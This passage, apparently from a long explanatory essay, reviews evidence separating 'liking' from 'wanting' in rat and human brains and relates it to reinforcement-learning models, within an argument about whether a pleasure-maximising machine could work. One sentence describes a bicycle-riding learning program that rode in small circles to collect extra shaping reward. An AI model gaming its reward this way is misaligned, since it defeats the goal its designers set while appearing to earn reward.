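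Damage to the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the accumbens, has a much larger effect. In 1962 two researchers reported that rats with damage in and around the lateral hypothalamus stopped eating, resisted sweetened milk and let it dribble from their mouths. Later researchers damaged smaller areas and found that rats showed disgust at sugar only if the damage included the ventral pallidum. Temporarily silencing its rear half has the same effect. Castro and colleagues describe it as the only known site where damage or silencing replaces liking for sweetness with disgust.

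The rear half of the ventral pallidum also contains a hotspot of about 0.8 cubic millimetres, where DAMGO increases both liking reactions and eating. In the front half, DAMGO reduces both. Another drug, bicuculline, made rats eat more wherever researchers injected it in the ventral pallidum, but never changed their facial reactions.

Castro and Berridge (2017), in *Opioid and orexin hedonic hotspots in rat orbitofrontal cortex and insula*, mapped two more hotspots in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. One is in the orbitofrontal cortex, which in people lies just above the eyes, and the other is at the back of the insula, a region folded inward at the side of the brain. They tested both opioids and orexin, a chemical messenger involved in hunger and arousal. The same stimulation lowers liking in a long stretch of cortex between the two hotspots. Later experiments confirmed both hotspots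 without drugs, by making neurons there sensitive to light and then shining light on them, which doubled the number of liking reactions to sugar.

The most recently reported hotspot is in the olfactory tubercle, a region next to the accumbens that receives signals about smell. Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, injected three drugs near the tubercle's inner edge in 13 rats. DAMGO raised the number of liking reactions to 173 per cent of the number after a control injection, orexin to 183 per cent, and muscimol, which inhibits neurons, to 198 per cent. In 12 other rats injected towards the outer edge, none of the drugs increased liking reactions, and DAMGO reduced them to 61 per cent of the control level.

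Murata and Berridge suggest that the hotspots work as a network, so that stimulating one recruits the others. Their evidence for this is weak. After DAMGO injections in the olfactory tubercle, they found more active neurons in the hotspots of the ventral pallidum and the orbitofrontal cortex, but neither increase remained statistically significant when they corrected for testing 22 regions.

### Amplifying pleasure and creating it

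Murata and Berridge injected rats with drugs that made a sweet taste more pleasant, but none of these drugs made the rats stick out their tongues, a visible sign of liking, before the sugar arrived. This fits Muehlhauser and Helm's account, in which a hotspot adds pleasure to a sensation that is already there. A machine that relied on such a drug would also have to keep supplying people with sensations, so keeping them motionless on a drip might not be enough.

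The size of these effects is easy to overrate. The Michigan researchers chose a sugar concentration that normally produces a moderate number of liking reactions, so that they could see an increase. Murata and Berridge used a weaker 1 per cent solution because a very sweet one might already bring the count close to its maximum. Tripling the reactions to mildly sweet water might only make it as pleasant as syrup. The tests also covered only a minute of tasting within half an hour of an injection, so they can't show whether liking would stay high for a day or longer.

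The experiments show that direct stimulation can amplify liking, which is more support than the dopamine version of the drip story ever had. They weren't designed to test whether stimulation can raise liking above the level good food already produces and keep it there.

### Blocking opioids in people

People can rate their own pleasure, so experimenters don't have to infer it from their faces. In *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018) compared the same people with and without naloxone while scanning their brains. Participants saw erotic pictures, which are enjoyable in themselves, and symbols of rewards such as money. Naloxone reduced the pleasure of the erotic pictures more than that of the symbols.

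Naloxone also reduced activity in several brain regions when a reward appeared, but not while participants were waiting for one. These regions included the orbitofrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, which contains the nucleus accumbens. The timing suggests that the body's own opioids contribute to pleasure when people receive a reward, as they seem to in rats. But naloxone reaches opioid receptors all over the brain, so the result can't show that people have a hotspot in a particular place. It also doesn't show that adding opioids would raise pleasure above normal, only that blocking them lowers it.

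Tasting something sweet seems to release opioids in rats. *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating* (Janbandhu, Leung and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which rats that drank sugar or saccharin solution had more beta-endorphin, one of the body's own opioids, in their blood and in the fluid around their brains. Cutting a nerve that carries taste signals weakened the response to sugar, which suggests that the taste, not the calories, triggers the release.

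Janbandhu and colleagues conclude that opioids contribute to both liking and wanting, whereas dopamine is tied more selectively to wanting. Calling opioids the brain's pleasure chemicals, as popular writers once called dopamine, would therefore be too simple. Opioid stimulation of the accumbens increases liking reactions, but it also strengthens the response of neurons to cues that predict a reward, which is closer to wanting. The fact that rats ate more after injections in the cold spot also suggests that opioids contribute to wanting.

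Ratings also have problems. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (Rømer Thomsen, Whybrow and Kringelbach, 2015) reviews research on anhedonia, the loss of pleasure that is common in depression. Clinicians usually measure it with questionnaires about how much a person has enjoyed things lately or would enjoy them. Some depressed patients report little enjoyment on these questionnaires but seem to respond normally to a pleasant thing in front of them. They may still like it at the time but value it less when they think about it. If so, a machine that relied on questionnaires would produce a different result from one that measured pleasure as it happened.

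### Wanting and liking in the scanner

Liking and wanting usually rise and fall together, so a brain scan of someone enjoying a reward can't easily separate them. Weber, Kahnt and colleagues (2018) used a game to separate them in *Frontostriatal pathways gate processing of behaviorally relevant reward dimensions*. In the scanner, 28 people rated how much they wanted and how much they liked various everyday items, such as a set of pick-up sticks. They played a game in which they won half of the items and lost the rest, then rated them all again.

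The two ratings were strongly correlated (about 0.8), but the game affected them differently. After winning an item, people wanted it less than before, presumably because they now had it, but liked it just as much. After losing an item, they liked it less than before but wanted it just as much.

Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, followed the wanting ratings, and activity in the central part of the orbitofrontal cortex followed the liking ratings, regardless of which question the person was answering. Activity in the ventral striatum instead followed whichever rating the person was making at the time. A machine that monitored only the ventral striatum might therefore be unable to distinguish an increase in a person's enjoyment from an increase in wanting.

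The separation between liking and wanting in the cortex is modest. When Weber and colleagues repeated the analysis with regions taken from earlier research, activity in the central orbitofrontal cortex still followed liking and not wanting, but the difference between the two was no longer statistically significant. Participants judged pictures of objects, so their ratings reflect how much they liked the idea of an item more than any pleasure in using it.

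### What is not known about human hotspots

A region can be active during pleasure without producing it. *Can they Feel?*, which discusses pain and pleasure in patients who may be conscious but unable to respond, distinguishes areas that cause pleasure from areas that only *code* it, meaning their activity rises and falls with it. In *The Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Rolls (2025) makes a claim about coding when he describes the orbitofrontal cortex as representing how rewarding tastes, touches and facial expressions are. Hotspots are thought to cause pleasure, and the evidence for this comes from stimulating rodents' brains directly with drugs or light.

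The closest human evidence comes from people with damage to the ventral pallidum, who have reportedly lost some or all of their ability to feel pleasure, as we would expect from the rat experiments. These cases suggest that the ventral pallidum is necessary for normal pleasure in people too, but they can't show that stimulating part of it would produce more pleasure than normal.

Researchers do not know whether people have hotspots in the same places as rats, how large those would be, or whether stimulating one would feel like anything. The rat maps also cover only sweet tastes, so a site that makes sugar more pleasant may or may not do the same for music or a friend's company.

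## Wanting: dopamine, pursuit and the evidence that it is separate from liking

Rats that ate more after an opioid injection, even though they liked sugar less, must have been driven by something other than liking. Kent Berridge, who helped to map the hedonic hotspots, and Terry Robinson, who studies addiction, attribute such behaviour to wanting, or incentive salience. They have argued since 1989 that wanting depends on dopamine and liking does not. The case against the dopamine version of the drip argument rests largely on that claim.

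### How a cue becomes attractive

If a metal lever slides out of the wall shortly before a rat receives sugar, the rat often approaches the lever, sniffs it and nibbles it, even though this does not bring the sugar any sooner. *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) explains such behaviour as a change in how the brain represents a cue. The lever starts as neutral information. Once it has incentive salience, it attracts the rat's attention, and the rat will approach it and work for it. Similarly, some drug users seek out pebbles that look like lumps of the drug, according to *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Terry Robinson and Berridge, 2024).

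How strongly a cue attracts an animal depends on what the animal has learned about it and on the animal's current state. As Berridge recounts, Dalbir Bindra proposed in the 1970s that a cue takes on some of the attraction of the reward it predicts. Frederick Toates added in the 1980s that hunger, thirst and other bodily states change this attraction. The setting matters too. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette for most of a long flight, but start to near the end, when they will soon be able to have one.

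Berridge and Robinson put "wanting" in quotation marks because they mean a brain process that differs from a considered preference and can drive behaviour even when a person feels no desire. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, distinguish how good someone expects a thing to be, how good it turns out to be, and how strongly a cue for it draws them to choose it. Mary might expect only a little pleasure from the cake, and be right, yet feel a powerful pull in front of the bakery. Zhang and colleagues call this an "irrational want", because the pull is stronger than her own expectations would justify.

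Wanting is harder to distinguish from the quantities in reinforcement learning. A prediction error changes what an agent has learned, whereas wanting affects what the agent does now. But some researchers have equated wanting with learned value, V, which prediction errors build up over repeated experience. On that account, a cue can become more attractive only after the animal experiences the reward again. Berridge and his colleagues hold that a cue can become attractive as soon as the brain's state changes.

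Recordings of dopamine neurons can't show which of these accounts is right, because both can explain why the neurons fire at a light that predicts juice. The older theory that dopamine is pleasure could also explain it if the light itself had become pleasant, though it would then be odd for the juice to produce no response. Berridge and Robinson therefore set out to change the amount of dopamine in the brain and measure pursuit and liking separately.

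### Removing dopamine

In the 1980s, the leading theory was that dopamine produces the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. The neuroscientist Roy Wise had developed it to explain why animals stop working for rewards when a drug blocks their dopamine receptors. He later withdrew the claim that such drugs reduce pleasure, but by then it had spread widely.

Berridge and Robinson tested the theory on rats whose brains they had injected with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons. The rats lost up to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the neostriatum, a larger structure nearby. Such rats can still walk, chew and swallow, at least under some conditions, but they will starve with food in front of them unless someone feeds them artificially.

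When Berridge and Robinson put sugar or quinine directly into the rats' mouths, the rats showed normal liking and disgust. These reactions might have been leftover reflexes, so the researchers ran two more experiments. In one, they paired a sweet taste with illness, and the rats learned to show disgust at it. In the other, they gave the rats diazepam, a tranquilliser that makes tastes more pleasant to healthy rats, and it increased these rats' liking reactions too. Experience and a drug could therefore still change the rats' liking, though the rats had almost no dopamine and no interest in finding food.

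*Dopamine in the Brain* describes a related experiment on mice genetically altered so that they could not make dopamine. The mice could learn where to find food in a T-shaped maze if researchers first gave them caffeine, which made them active enough to run. They showed what they had learned on a later day, after L-DOPA had restored their dopamine. The researchers concluded that mice need dopamine to seek rewards but not to like them or learn about them. The result counts against the view that all reward learning depends on dopamine prediction errors. It is weaker evidence about liking, because choosing the correct arm of a maze is a poorer indicator of pleasure than a facial reaction.

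Human studies also support the separation of wanting from liking. Terry Robinson and Berridge report that when researchers blocked or depleted dopamine in volunteers, the volunteers' ratings of drugs and other rewards showed that they wanted them less but liked them as much as before. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine neurons, gave normal ratings to sugar and to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes, even when they were apathetic about these and other rewards.

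The human evidence is less decisive than the rat evidence because neither Parkinson's disease nor the drugs that volunteers can safely take will remove nearly all the dopamine from the accumbens. None of these experiments tested the effect of raising dopamine, which could increase liking even if normal liking doesn't need dopamine.

### Raising dopamine

Rømer Thomsen and colleagues review experiments in which researchers raised dopamine in animals. The animals ran more eagerly towards sweet rewards, ate more and worked harder for food, but did not reliably show more liking. In one experiment, by Peciña and colleagues, mutant mice with unusually high dopamine worked harder than ordinary mice for sweet food but didn't seem to like its taste more than ordinary mice did.

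Doctors have also raised dopamine in very many people to treat Parkinson's disease. Unmedicated patients are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or develop behavioural addictions. Under treatment, some develop strong new urges to gamble, shop, binge on food or seek sex. Terry Robinson and Berridge put the proportion at up to 45 per cent among patients who take dopamine agonists, drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Fleury, Pirondini and colleagues (2026), in *Parkinson's disease under dopamine replacement therapy as a human framework*, write more cautiously of "a significant subset". They add that L-DOPA alone can cause the same problems, though agonists are the usual cause. Women more often develop compulsive buying and binge eating, and men compulsive gambling and sexual behaviour.

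Some patients become compulsive about the medication itself. They take far more than their doctors prescribe, and a few visit several neurologists to get extra prescriptions. Their craving can continue, and even intensify, just after a dose, which doesn't fit doctors' first assumption that these patients were trying to escape the misery of a dose wearing off. Nor do they necessarily like the medication more than other patients do. One brain-imaging study found that, among these patients, those who released more dopamine after taking L-DOPA reported wanting the drug more compulsively, but not liking it more.

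Fleury and colleagues warn against treating these patients as a straightforward model of addiction. They have a degenerative brain disease, and they began taking the drug on medical advice. Many patients on the same drugs never develop a compulsion, so dopamine alone can't explain it. Still, if extra dopamine reliably caused bliss, we should have seen that by now in people who take L-DOPA every day for years. Raising dopamine in everyone could instead make many people gamble or shop compulsively, perhaps without enjoying either more than they did before.

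An experiment on rats separates wanting from liking even more starkly. Researchers placed a rod that gives mildly painful electric shocks in the rats' cage. Normal rats touch such a rod once or twice and then avoid it. Whenever other rats came near the rod, the researchers used light to stimulate amygdala neurons that activate the dopamine circuits for wanting. These rats hovered over the rod, touched it repeatedly, and climbed over a barrier to get back to it. When the researchers paired the same stimulation with sugar, rats pursued sugar and ignored cocaine, and when they paired it with cocaine, rats did the reverse.

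Terry Robinson and Berridge call this "wanting what hurts". They argue that the stimulation doesn't make the shocks pleasant, because it doesn't increase liking in other tests. If so, an animal can be strongly drawn to something it doesn't like at all. They suspect this happens in people only in a few extreme cases.

### Working for drugs that people cannot feel

In a study by Fischman and Foltin, cocaine users could press one button for an infusion of cocaine or another for a different dose or salt water. On one day, the only choices were salt water and a very low dose of cocaine. The users reported no pleasure or arousal from the dose, and the researchers detected no change in their hearts or blood pressure. The users said that both buttons were worthless and delivered only salt water, yet they kept pressing the cocaine button more often.

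When asked how this could be, Fischman explained that the users did not think they were choosing cocaine. They often insisted that they had tried both buttons equally, but the record of their presses showed that they had not.

Lamb and colleagues (1991) obtained a similar result with morphine. People who used opioids worked for a very low dose that they described as a placebo, but did not work for an actual placebo. The researchers concluded that people did not seem to need to like morphine or feel euphoria to keep working for it. Terry Robinson and Berridge see both studies as examples of wanting without conscious desire or conscious pleasure.

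These studies are good evidence that people will work for something without feeling pleasure from it. They are weaker evidence that wanting is separate from liking, since Berridge holds that liking can occur without being felt. The results could also be explained without a special process of wanting. If the low dose registered as reward somewhere in the brain, the users could have learned to press the button without knowing why. Whichever explanation is right, a machine that measured pleasure by what people keep choosing would count an infusion as a success even if nobody felt any pleasure from it.

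### The salt experiment

Nearly all the evidence so far is compatible with the view that wanting is just learned value. Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, designed an experiment to challenge that view. (Mike Robinson is a different psychologist from Terry Robinson.) They looked for a cue that an animal had only ever associated with something unpleasant, and a bodily state that would make the animal want the cue before it could learn that the cue's value had changed.

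Each of 12 rats had a tube that delivered liquid into its mouth. When one lever slid out of the wall, with a sound such as a tone, the tube delivered a 9 per cent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, predicted sugar water, and a third lever predicted nothing. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

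After at least 50 pairings, the researchers gave the rats two injections that made them short of salt overnight. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so the rats had never been short of it before. The next day, the levers appeared without any liquid. As soon as the salt lever came out, the rats went to it and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever and the third lever did not change, so the shortage had not simply made them more active.

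None of the rats had yet tasted salt while short of it. The researchers delivered the solution again later that day, and the rats then showed 40 times as many liking reactions to it as before. Several days later, when they had recovered from the shortage, the salt lever lost most of its attraction, again without the rats tasting the strong solution first.

If the lever's attraction were a stored value that only prediction errors could change, the lever should still have repelled the rats at the start of the test. Instead, because they remembered that it predicted a salty taste, it attracted them when their bodies needed salt.

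Earlier experiments are evidence against explaining this by deliberate reasoning, in which a rat works out that it needs salt and that the lever signals salt. Rats that had learned to perform an action for salt did not perform it more when they first became short of salt. They did so only after they had tasted salt in that state and found it good. Mike Robinson and Berridge conclude that a cue can attract an animal before the animal has learned that it would enjoy the outcome.

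The experiment separates wanting from new learning, but not from liking. In over 80 per cent of the rats, the salt lever itself also produced liking reactions before any salt arrived. Dopamine's role is uncertain. Mike Robinson and Berridge found more activity in the part of the midbrain that contains dopamine neurons, but *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in rats' nucleus accumbens had no effect on their appetite for salt. That experiment did not repeat the lever test, and dopamine could act elsewhere in the brain, but the result still counts against the claim that all wanting depends on dopamine in the accumbens.

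### How wanting can change before learning

Zhang and colleagues had already proposed a formula for such sudden changes. It combines the learned value from ordinary temporal-difference learning, r + γV(next), with a positive number, κ (kappa), that represents the current state of the body and brain. When the state is the same as during training, κ is 1 and wanting equals learned value. Appetite, or a drug that stimulates the dopamine system, raises κ above 1, and a full stomach lowers it below 1.

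Where a state makes a reward more or less attractive, κ multiplies the reward:

wanting = κr + γV(next)

Where a state can turn something repellent into something attractive, the model adds the logarithm of κ instead:

wanting = r + log κ + γV(next)

In their simulations, Zhang and colleagues gave a cue for disgustingly strong salt a learned value of about −1.3. If nothing of value follows the salt, the last term is zero, and the two formulas give these results (with natural logarithms):

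| κ | Wanting if κ multiplies | Wanting if log κ is added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| 2 | −2.6 | −0.61 |
| 4 | −5.2 | 0.09 |
| 5 | −6.5 | 0.31 |

Multiplication would make the hungry rat flee the lever faster, whereas addition makes the lever attractive once κ passes about 3.7. The learned value of −1.3 stays in memory throughout, so the rat avoids the lever again when it has recovered and κ returns to 1.

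The real rats approached the lever before they tasted the salt again, but a rat that could change its estimate of the lever's value only by learning would have to taste the salt several times first. Suppose the lever's value starts at −1.3, the salt is now worth 0.3, and each taste corrects half of the remaining error. The lever's value would rise to −0.5 after one taste, −0.1 after two and 0.1 after three.

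Zhang and colleagues add the same amount to the value of each salt solution, which keeps the solutions in order, so the least disgusting one becomes the most attractive. Reversing the values with a negative κ would have made the most disgusting solution the most attractive. They also give each appetite its own κ, so a shortage of salt need not make a sugar lever more attractive.

They tested the multiplying version with amphetamine, a drug that raises dopamine. Rats learned that one cue predicted a second cue, which predicted sugar. The first cue gave the most information about what was coming. The second came just before the sugar, so it should produce the most wanting, and the sugar should produce the most liking. In the formula, κ multiplies only the reward immediately ahead. If the sugar is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, raising κ from 1 to 2 increases wanting at the second cue from 1 to 2 but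 leaves it at 0.9 at the first.

The researchers recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum. Amphetamine mainly strengthened the neurons' response to the second cue, and so did a course of high doses that had ended a month earlier. The rats also poked their noses into the sugar dish much more during the second cue than during the first. If amphetamine had mainly increased pleasure, the neurons' response to the sugar should have grown most.

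The model doesn't specify how large κ should be for a given shortage of salt or dose of amphetamine, so although it can describe the rats' reversal, it could equally have described a smaller change or none. There are also other ways to build bodily needs into a learning formula. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* gives an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learner a measure of how far its body is from a healthy balance, and uses this to model how a need for salt changes the response to its taste. The salt experiment shows that stored value can't fully explain wanting, but not that κ is the right addition.

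### Objections to the separation

Some researchers accept that dopamine doesn't produce liking but doubt that it makes rewards more attractive. *Putting desire on a budget* reports that when food is freely available, changing an animal's dopamine does not change which food it prefers. When the preferred food requires work, an animal with more dopamine works harder to get it. Dopamine might therefore make animals less deterred by effort instead of making the food more attractive, which would explain why mice with high dopamine work harder for sugar. The distinction would matter little to someone trying to maximise pleasure, because on either account people with more dopamine would make more effort without enjoying the results more.

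The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls describes wanting and liking as much more closely connected. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (Rolls, 2025), he argues that the same genes and brain systems produce both motivation and emotion. Motivation is an animal's state while it acts to obtain a reward it anticipates, and emotion is the state that follows when the reward arrives or fails to arrive. If he is right, wanting and liking should normally rise and fall together, and diverge mainly when something interferes with these brain systems.

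Much of the evidence that wanting and liking are separate comes from experiments in which researchers poisoned dopamine neurons, altered genes, injected drugs or stimulated the amygdala with light. The salt experiment used a need that occurs in nature, but liking rose along with wanting. The game described by Weber and colleagues, in which people won and lost small items, separated the two without drugs, though ratings of wanting and liking were still strongly correlated. So it is reasonable to think that people mostly want what they like. But a machine that drugged people or wired up their brains would also be interfering artificially, so the usual connection between wanting and liking might not hold.

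Rolls also defines a reward as anything an animal will work for. By that definition, the unnoticeable dose of cocaine and the rod that shocked rats were both rewards, so part of the disagreement is about words. The definition is useful for studying how animals learn to act, but a machine can't use it to determine whether people also enjoy what they work for.

Some drugs that raise dopamine, such as cocaine and amphetamine, make people euphoric, which is a harder problem for Berridge and Robinson. They acknowledged in 1998 that this might not fit their theory. One reply is that these drugs also affect other brain chemicals, which could produce the euphoria. In the studies where people had less dopamine, they wanted drugs less but liked them as much, which supports this reply. But Ferreri and colleagues (2019) found that drugs acting on dopamine changed how much pleasure people took in music,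 and the reply is harder to apply to that finding.

Music may be a special case. Much of its pleasure comes from expecting a phrase to resolve and then hearing it resolve, so a drug that changed anticipation could also change how much people enjoy music, even if it didn't change how much they enjoy sugar. This explanation is speculative, but the strict claim that dopamine never affects pleasure now looks too strong. Even if dopamine contributes to some pleasures, more of it wouldn't necessarily bring lasting bliss, and the patients with compulsions are a reason to expect something much worse.

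## Whether pleasure is the signal that teaches the brain what to value

If dopamine neurons carry a prediction error, some other part of the brain has to supply r, the reward itself. Liking is the obvious candidate. It occurs when an animal receives something, hunger increases it, and sugar produces more of it than quinine does. If liking is r, step 2 of the drip argument still holds with liking in place of dopamine. A machine that raised people's pleasure would then also train them to value whatever they were doing at the time.

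If pleasure is the signal that teaches the brain what to value, then whatever an animal likes should gain value for that animal, and nothing should gain value unless the animal likes it or it leads to something the animal likes.

### Pleasure as a correction to a learned guess

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who models the brain as a reinforcement learner, has worked out one version of the idea. In his model, the brain gives every thought a valuation, and people tend to act on thoughts with high valuations. The valuation is a weighted average of V, a guess the person has learned from experience, and *hedonic tone*, a signal that corresponds roughly to liking and comes from genetically specified circuits.

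The weights can shift towards either signal. When hedonic tone dominates, it sets the valuation and corrects the guess. Byrnes's example is someone who spends ten seconds thinking about nothing except the massage they are enjoying. During those seconds, the brain moves its guess about that state of mind towards the hedonic tone, h:

V(massage) ← V(massage) + α[h − V(massage)]

The thought of booking another massage next week resembles that state of mind, so the prediction rises too, and the person feels drawn to the idea.

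When the guess dominates, the valuation simply defers to it. This happens when someone puzzles over a maths problem in their head, with no bodily pleasure or pain to correct them. If one thought leads to a more promising one, the brain raises its guess about the earlier thought:

V(earlier) ← V(earlier) + α[V(later) − V(earlier)]

This is temporal-difference learning with no reward and no discounting.

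With intermediate weights, a person can want to do something without liking it. Someone who feels cold will go upstairs for a sweater, even though the trip isn't pleasant. If the hedonic tone is −1, the guess is +3 and each counts for half, the valuation is +1, so the person goes.

Hedonic tone in this model is close to r but not the same. Suppose a massage gives a pleasure of 1 every second. If that pleasure were r, a ten-second massage would be worth 10 (without discounting) and a twenty-second one 20. Under Byrnes's correction rule, the guess moves towards 1 in both cases and gets closer to it during the longer massage. So if Byrnes is right, a pleasure-maximiser that added up seconds of pleasure would compute a total that people's brains do not compute.

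When Byrnes published this account, he put the chance that he would find it importantly wrong within a year or two at perhaps 30 per cent. He often hears the objection that people get great pleasure from friendship and discovery, which seem quite unlike innate drives such as thirst. He replies that an innate drive can respond to thoughts as well as to outside events. Programmers have built game-playing agents with a curiosity drive, which rewards them according to how their knowledge changes. Similarly, Byrnes expects that if someone lying in bed thinks of a sign that other people admire them, the thought will be innately rewarding, much as food is to a hungry person.

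A harder version of the objection is that genes can't specify an email from a close friend, because a person has to learn what emails are and who the friend is. Byrnes answers that the innate circuits receive input from dozens or hundreds of learned predictors of reactions such as disgust and arousal, and that these predictors can respond to things the genes don't specify. He admits he doesn't know in detail how most social instincts work. His answer makes it conceivable that an innate circuit could respond to such an email, but it isn't evidence that the brain has one.

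Thoughts can at least change what people value. In *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error*, participants imagined experiences involving several people they had initially liked equally. Afterwards, they reported liking the people in the more rewarding experiences more than people they had not imagined at all. No outside reward caused this change, but the experiment can't show whether the signal that did cause it was innate, as Byrnes's model requires.

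### Mice that learn without tasting

Researchers have run a harder test of the prediction that nothing gains value without being liked, by separating the taste of food from its nutrients. *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (Dayan, 2022) describes one method, the "electronic oesophagus". An animal licks one liquid while a tube delivers a different one straight into its stomach, so it can taste something bland and digest sugar, or the reverse.

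De Araujo and colleagues (2008) used mice that could not taste sweetness because they lacked Trpm5, a protein that taste cells need to detect it. The mice still learned to prefer a spout that had given them sugar, and sugar still released dopamine in their ventral striatum. Sucralose, a sweetener without calories, had neither effect.

*Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* describes a similar experiment. Sweet-blind mice received sugar on one side and sucralose on the other, on alternate days. Two groups later chose the sugar side 70 and 79 per cent of the time. A third group, which also lacked a type of neuron in the hypothalamus, chose it 50 per cent of the time, so it had no preference. The mice with the strongest preference also had the most active dopamine neurons.

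In mice with normal taste, nutrients can override a preference for sweetness. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* reports that mice offered a calorie-free sweetener and a fatty liquid preferred the sweetener at first, but within 48 hours were drinking almost only the fat. They also switched to the fat when the alternative was sugar with the same number of calories, so calories alone don't explain the switch.

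How signals from the gut reach the brain is less clear. The vagus nerve, which links the two, is the leading candidate, but the evidence reviewed in *Learning of food preferences* conflicts. In several studies, animals still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose after the nerve was cut below the diaphragm. In more recent work, silencing the gut cells that signal to the nerve, or blocking their connection with it, eliminated a learned preference for sugar over sucralose.

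So an animal can learn to value food without any pleasure from its taste. These experiments don't show whether it could learn without pleasure of any kind, because they measured what mice chose, and those choices can't reveal whether a mouse enjoys having sugar in its stomach. Byrnes could count the gut's signal as part of hedonic tone, but if hedonic tone includes whatever trains the guess, felt or unfelt, the claim that pleasure teaches value is true more or less by definition. That claim would also be of little use to the designers of a pleasure-maximiser, who presumably don't care about unfelt signals from the gut.

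### Pleasure as an advance on later value

Peter Dayan, who helped develop the prediction-error account of dopamine, draws a different lesson from these experiments. He proposes that nutrition is the real reward and liking is an early estimate of it. Taste provides this estimate immediately, while the gut takes so long to assess a mouthful that the animal has done many other things by then and can't easily tell which of them provided the nutrients.

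Adding early rewards to a learning problem is risky. One program that was learning to ride a bicycle got extra reward for progress towards its destination, and learned to ride in small circles. Ng and colleagues found a way to add hints without this danger, called *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives each state a potential, Φ, which is a guess at how promising the state is. At every step the agent then receives, on top of any real reward,

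F = γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

An agent gets a bonus when it moves to a more promising state and loses that bonus when it leaves. Riding in a circle therefore gains it no net bonus, because it returns to the potential it started with.

Suppose a rat can choose between three foods. The potential is 0 before it eats and 0 again once digestion is complete, and while the food is in between, the potential equals its sweetness. The real reward comes only at digestion, one step after the mouthful, and equals the food's nutritional worth. With γ = 0.9:

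| Food | Sweetness | Nutrition | Received at the mouthful | Received at digestion | Total, with digestion discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet but empty | 2 | 0 | 1.8 | −2 | 1.8 − 1.8 = 0 |
| Moderately sweet and nourishing | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0.9 |
| Bland but rich | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 + 1.8 = 1.8 |

Without the hints, the totals would be 0.9 times the nutrition, or 0, 0.9 and 1.8, the same as in the table. Sweetness affects when the rat gets its feedback, but not which food is best. For the middle food the estimate is perfect, so all the feedback comes with the mouthful and none with digestion.

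Dayan simulated how an animal would learn about three such foods. The simulated animal quickly came to value the sweet but empty food, then gradually lost interest in it. The bland but rich food gained value slowly and ended up valued most. Dayan knew of no experiment that had compared all three, though the mice that abandoned sweetener for fat behaved roughly as he would predict. He also cites a finding that real sugar and sucralose released the same amount of dopamine in the ventral striatum, which makes sense if a sweet taste alone can cause a prediction error. The results in sweet-blind mice are consistent with this, since those mice could not taste the sucralose.

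A perfect hint would have to last until the gut has finished assessing the food, and a taste is unlikely to last that long. When Dayan let the potential fade too early, the simulated animal's estimate rose quickly, dipped for a while and then recovered. Real animals that eat nutritious and empty pellets less than two minutes apart often credit the wrong pellet with the nourishment. Dayan's simulations also hold the potential fixed, whereas real animals come to find a food disgusting if sickness follows it. But learning that a food is nourishing changes how much animals want it far more than how much they like it.

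The idea may extend beyond food. Dayan and Aenne Brielmann have suggested that people enjoy looking at a picture when it prepares their sensory system for things they are likely to see later. Liking a picture would then also be an estimate of future benefit, though it isn't clear what wanting would be in this case.

If Dayan is right, permanent pleasure is hard to produce by ordinary means. His version has no discounting, so liking corresponds to the change in potential, Φ(next) − Φ(now). A person who stays in the most promising state gets no further liking from it, so a machine could sustain liking only by improving the person's state endlessly, as it would have to do to sustain prediction error. But Dayan allows that evolution may have given the brain the difference directly, without a potential behind it. A drug could then imitate the difference without causing the later drop that normally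 offsets it. The sums in the table would no longer cancel, and the drug would act like a real reward, much as the bicycle program's extra reward did.

### Reward as a return to balance

Nutrition is not valuable in itself either, since a meal that helps a hungry animal may harm a full one. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, therefore define reward by what an outcome does for the body. They picture the body's condition as a point in a space with one dimension for each thing it regulates, such as water or salt. As *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* explains, an animal's *drive* is the distance from that point to the ideal one. Reward is the amount by which the distance shrinks:

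r = drive(before) − drive(after)

In the simplest case, where water is the only need, a rat that is 4 millilitres short gets a reward of 1 for each of the first four millilitres it drinks and −1 for the fifth. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with reward defined this way, seeking reward amounts to keeping the body stable. In this example, a rat that made itself thirsty in order to enjoy drinking would end up worse off, because it would lose 4 as it dried out and regain 4 as it drank, and later rewards count for less.

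Reward of this kind is hard to equate with pleasure. A man who has been equally thirsty for an hour is no closer to balance and no further from it, so his reward is zero, but he feels bad. Animals also like sweeteners, even though these meet no bodily need and so should bring no reward. Dayan's estimate explains this by treating sweetness as a sign of the nutrients that usually follow. He also suggests that no outside event is a reward in its own right. Evolution may have given animals a potential that estimates something like how long they will live, and both the taste of food and its effect on the body would change that estimate.

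### Whether reward has a zero

A steady thirst feels bad and a warm bath feels good, and between them are experiences that feel like neither. Pleasure therefore seems to have a zero. Reward in reinforcement learning often doesn't need one. If an agent carries on indefinitely and somebody adds a constant c to the reward at every step, every return rises by the same amount:

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

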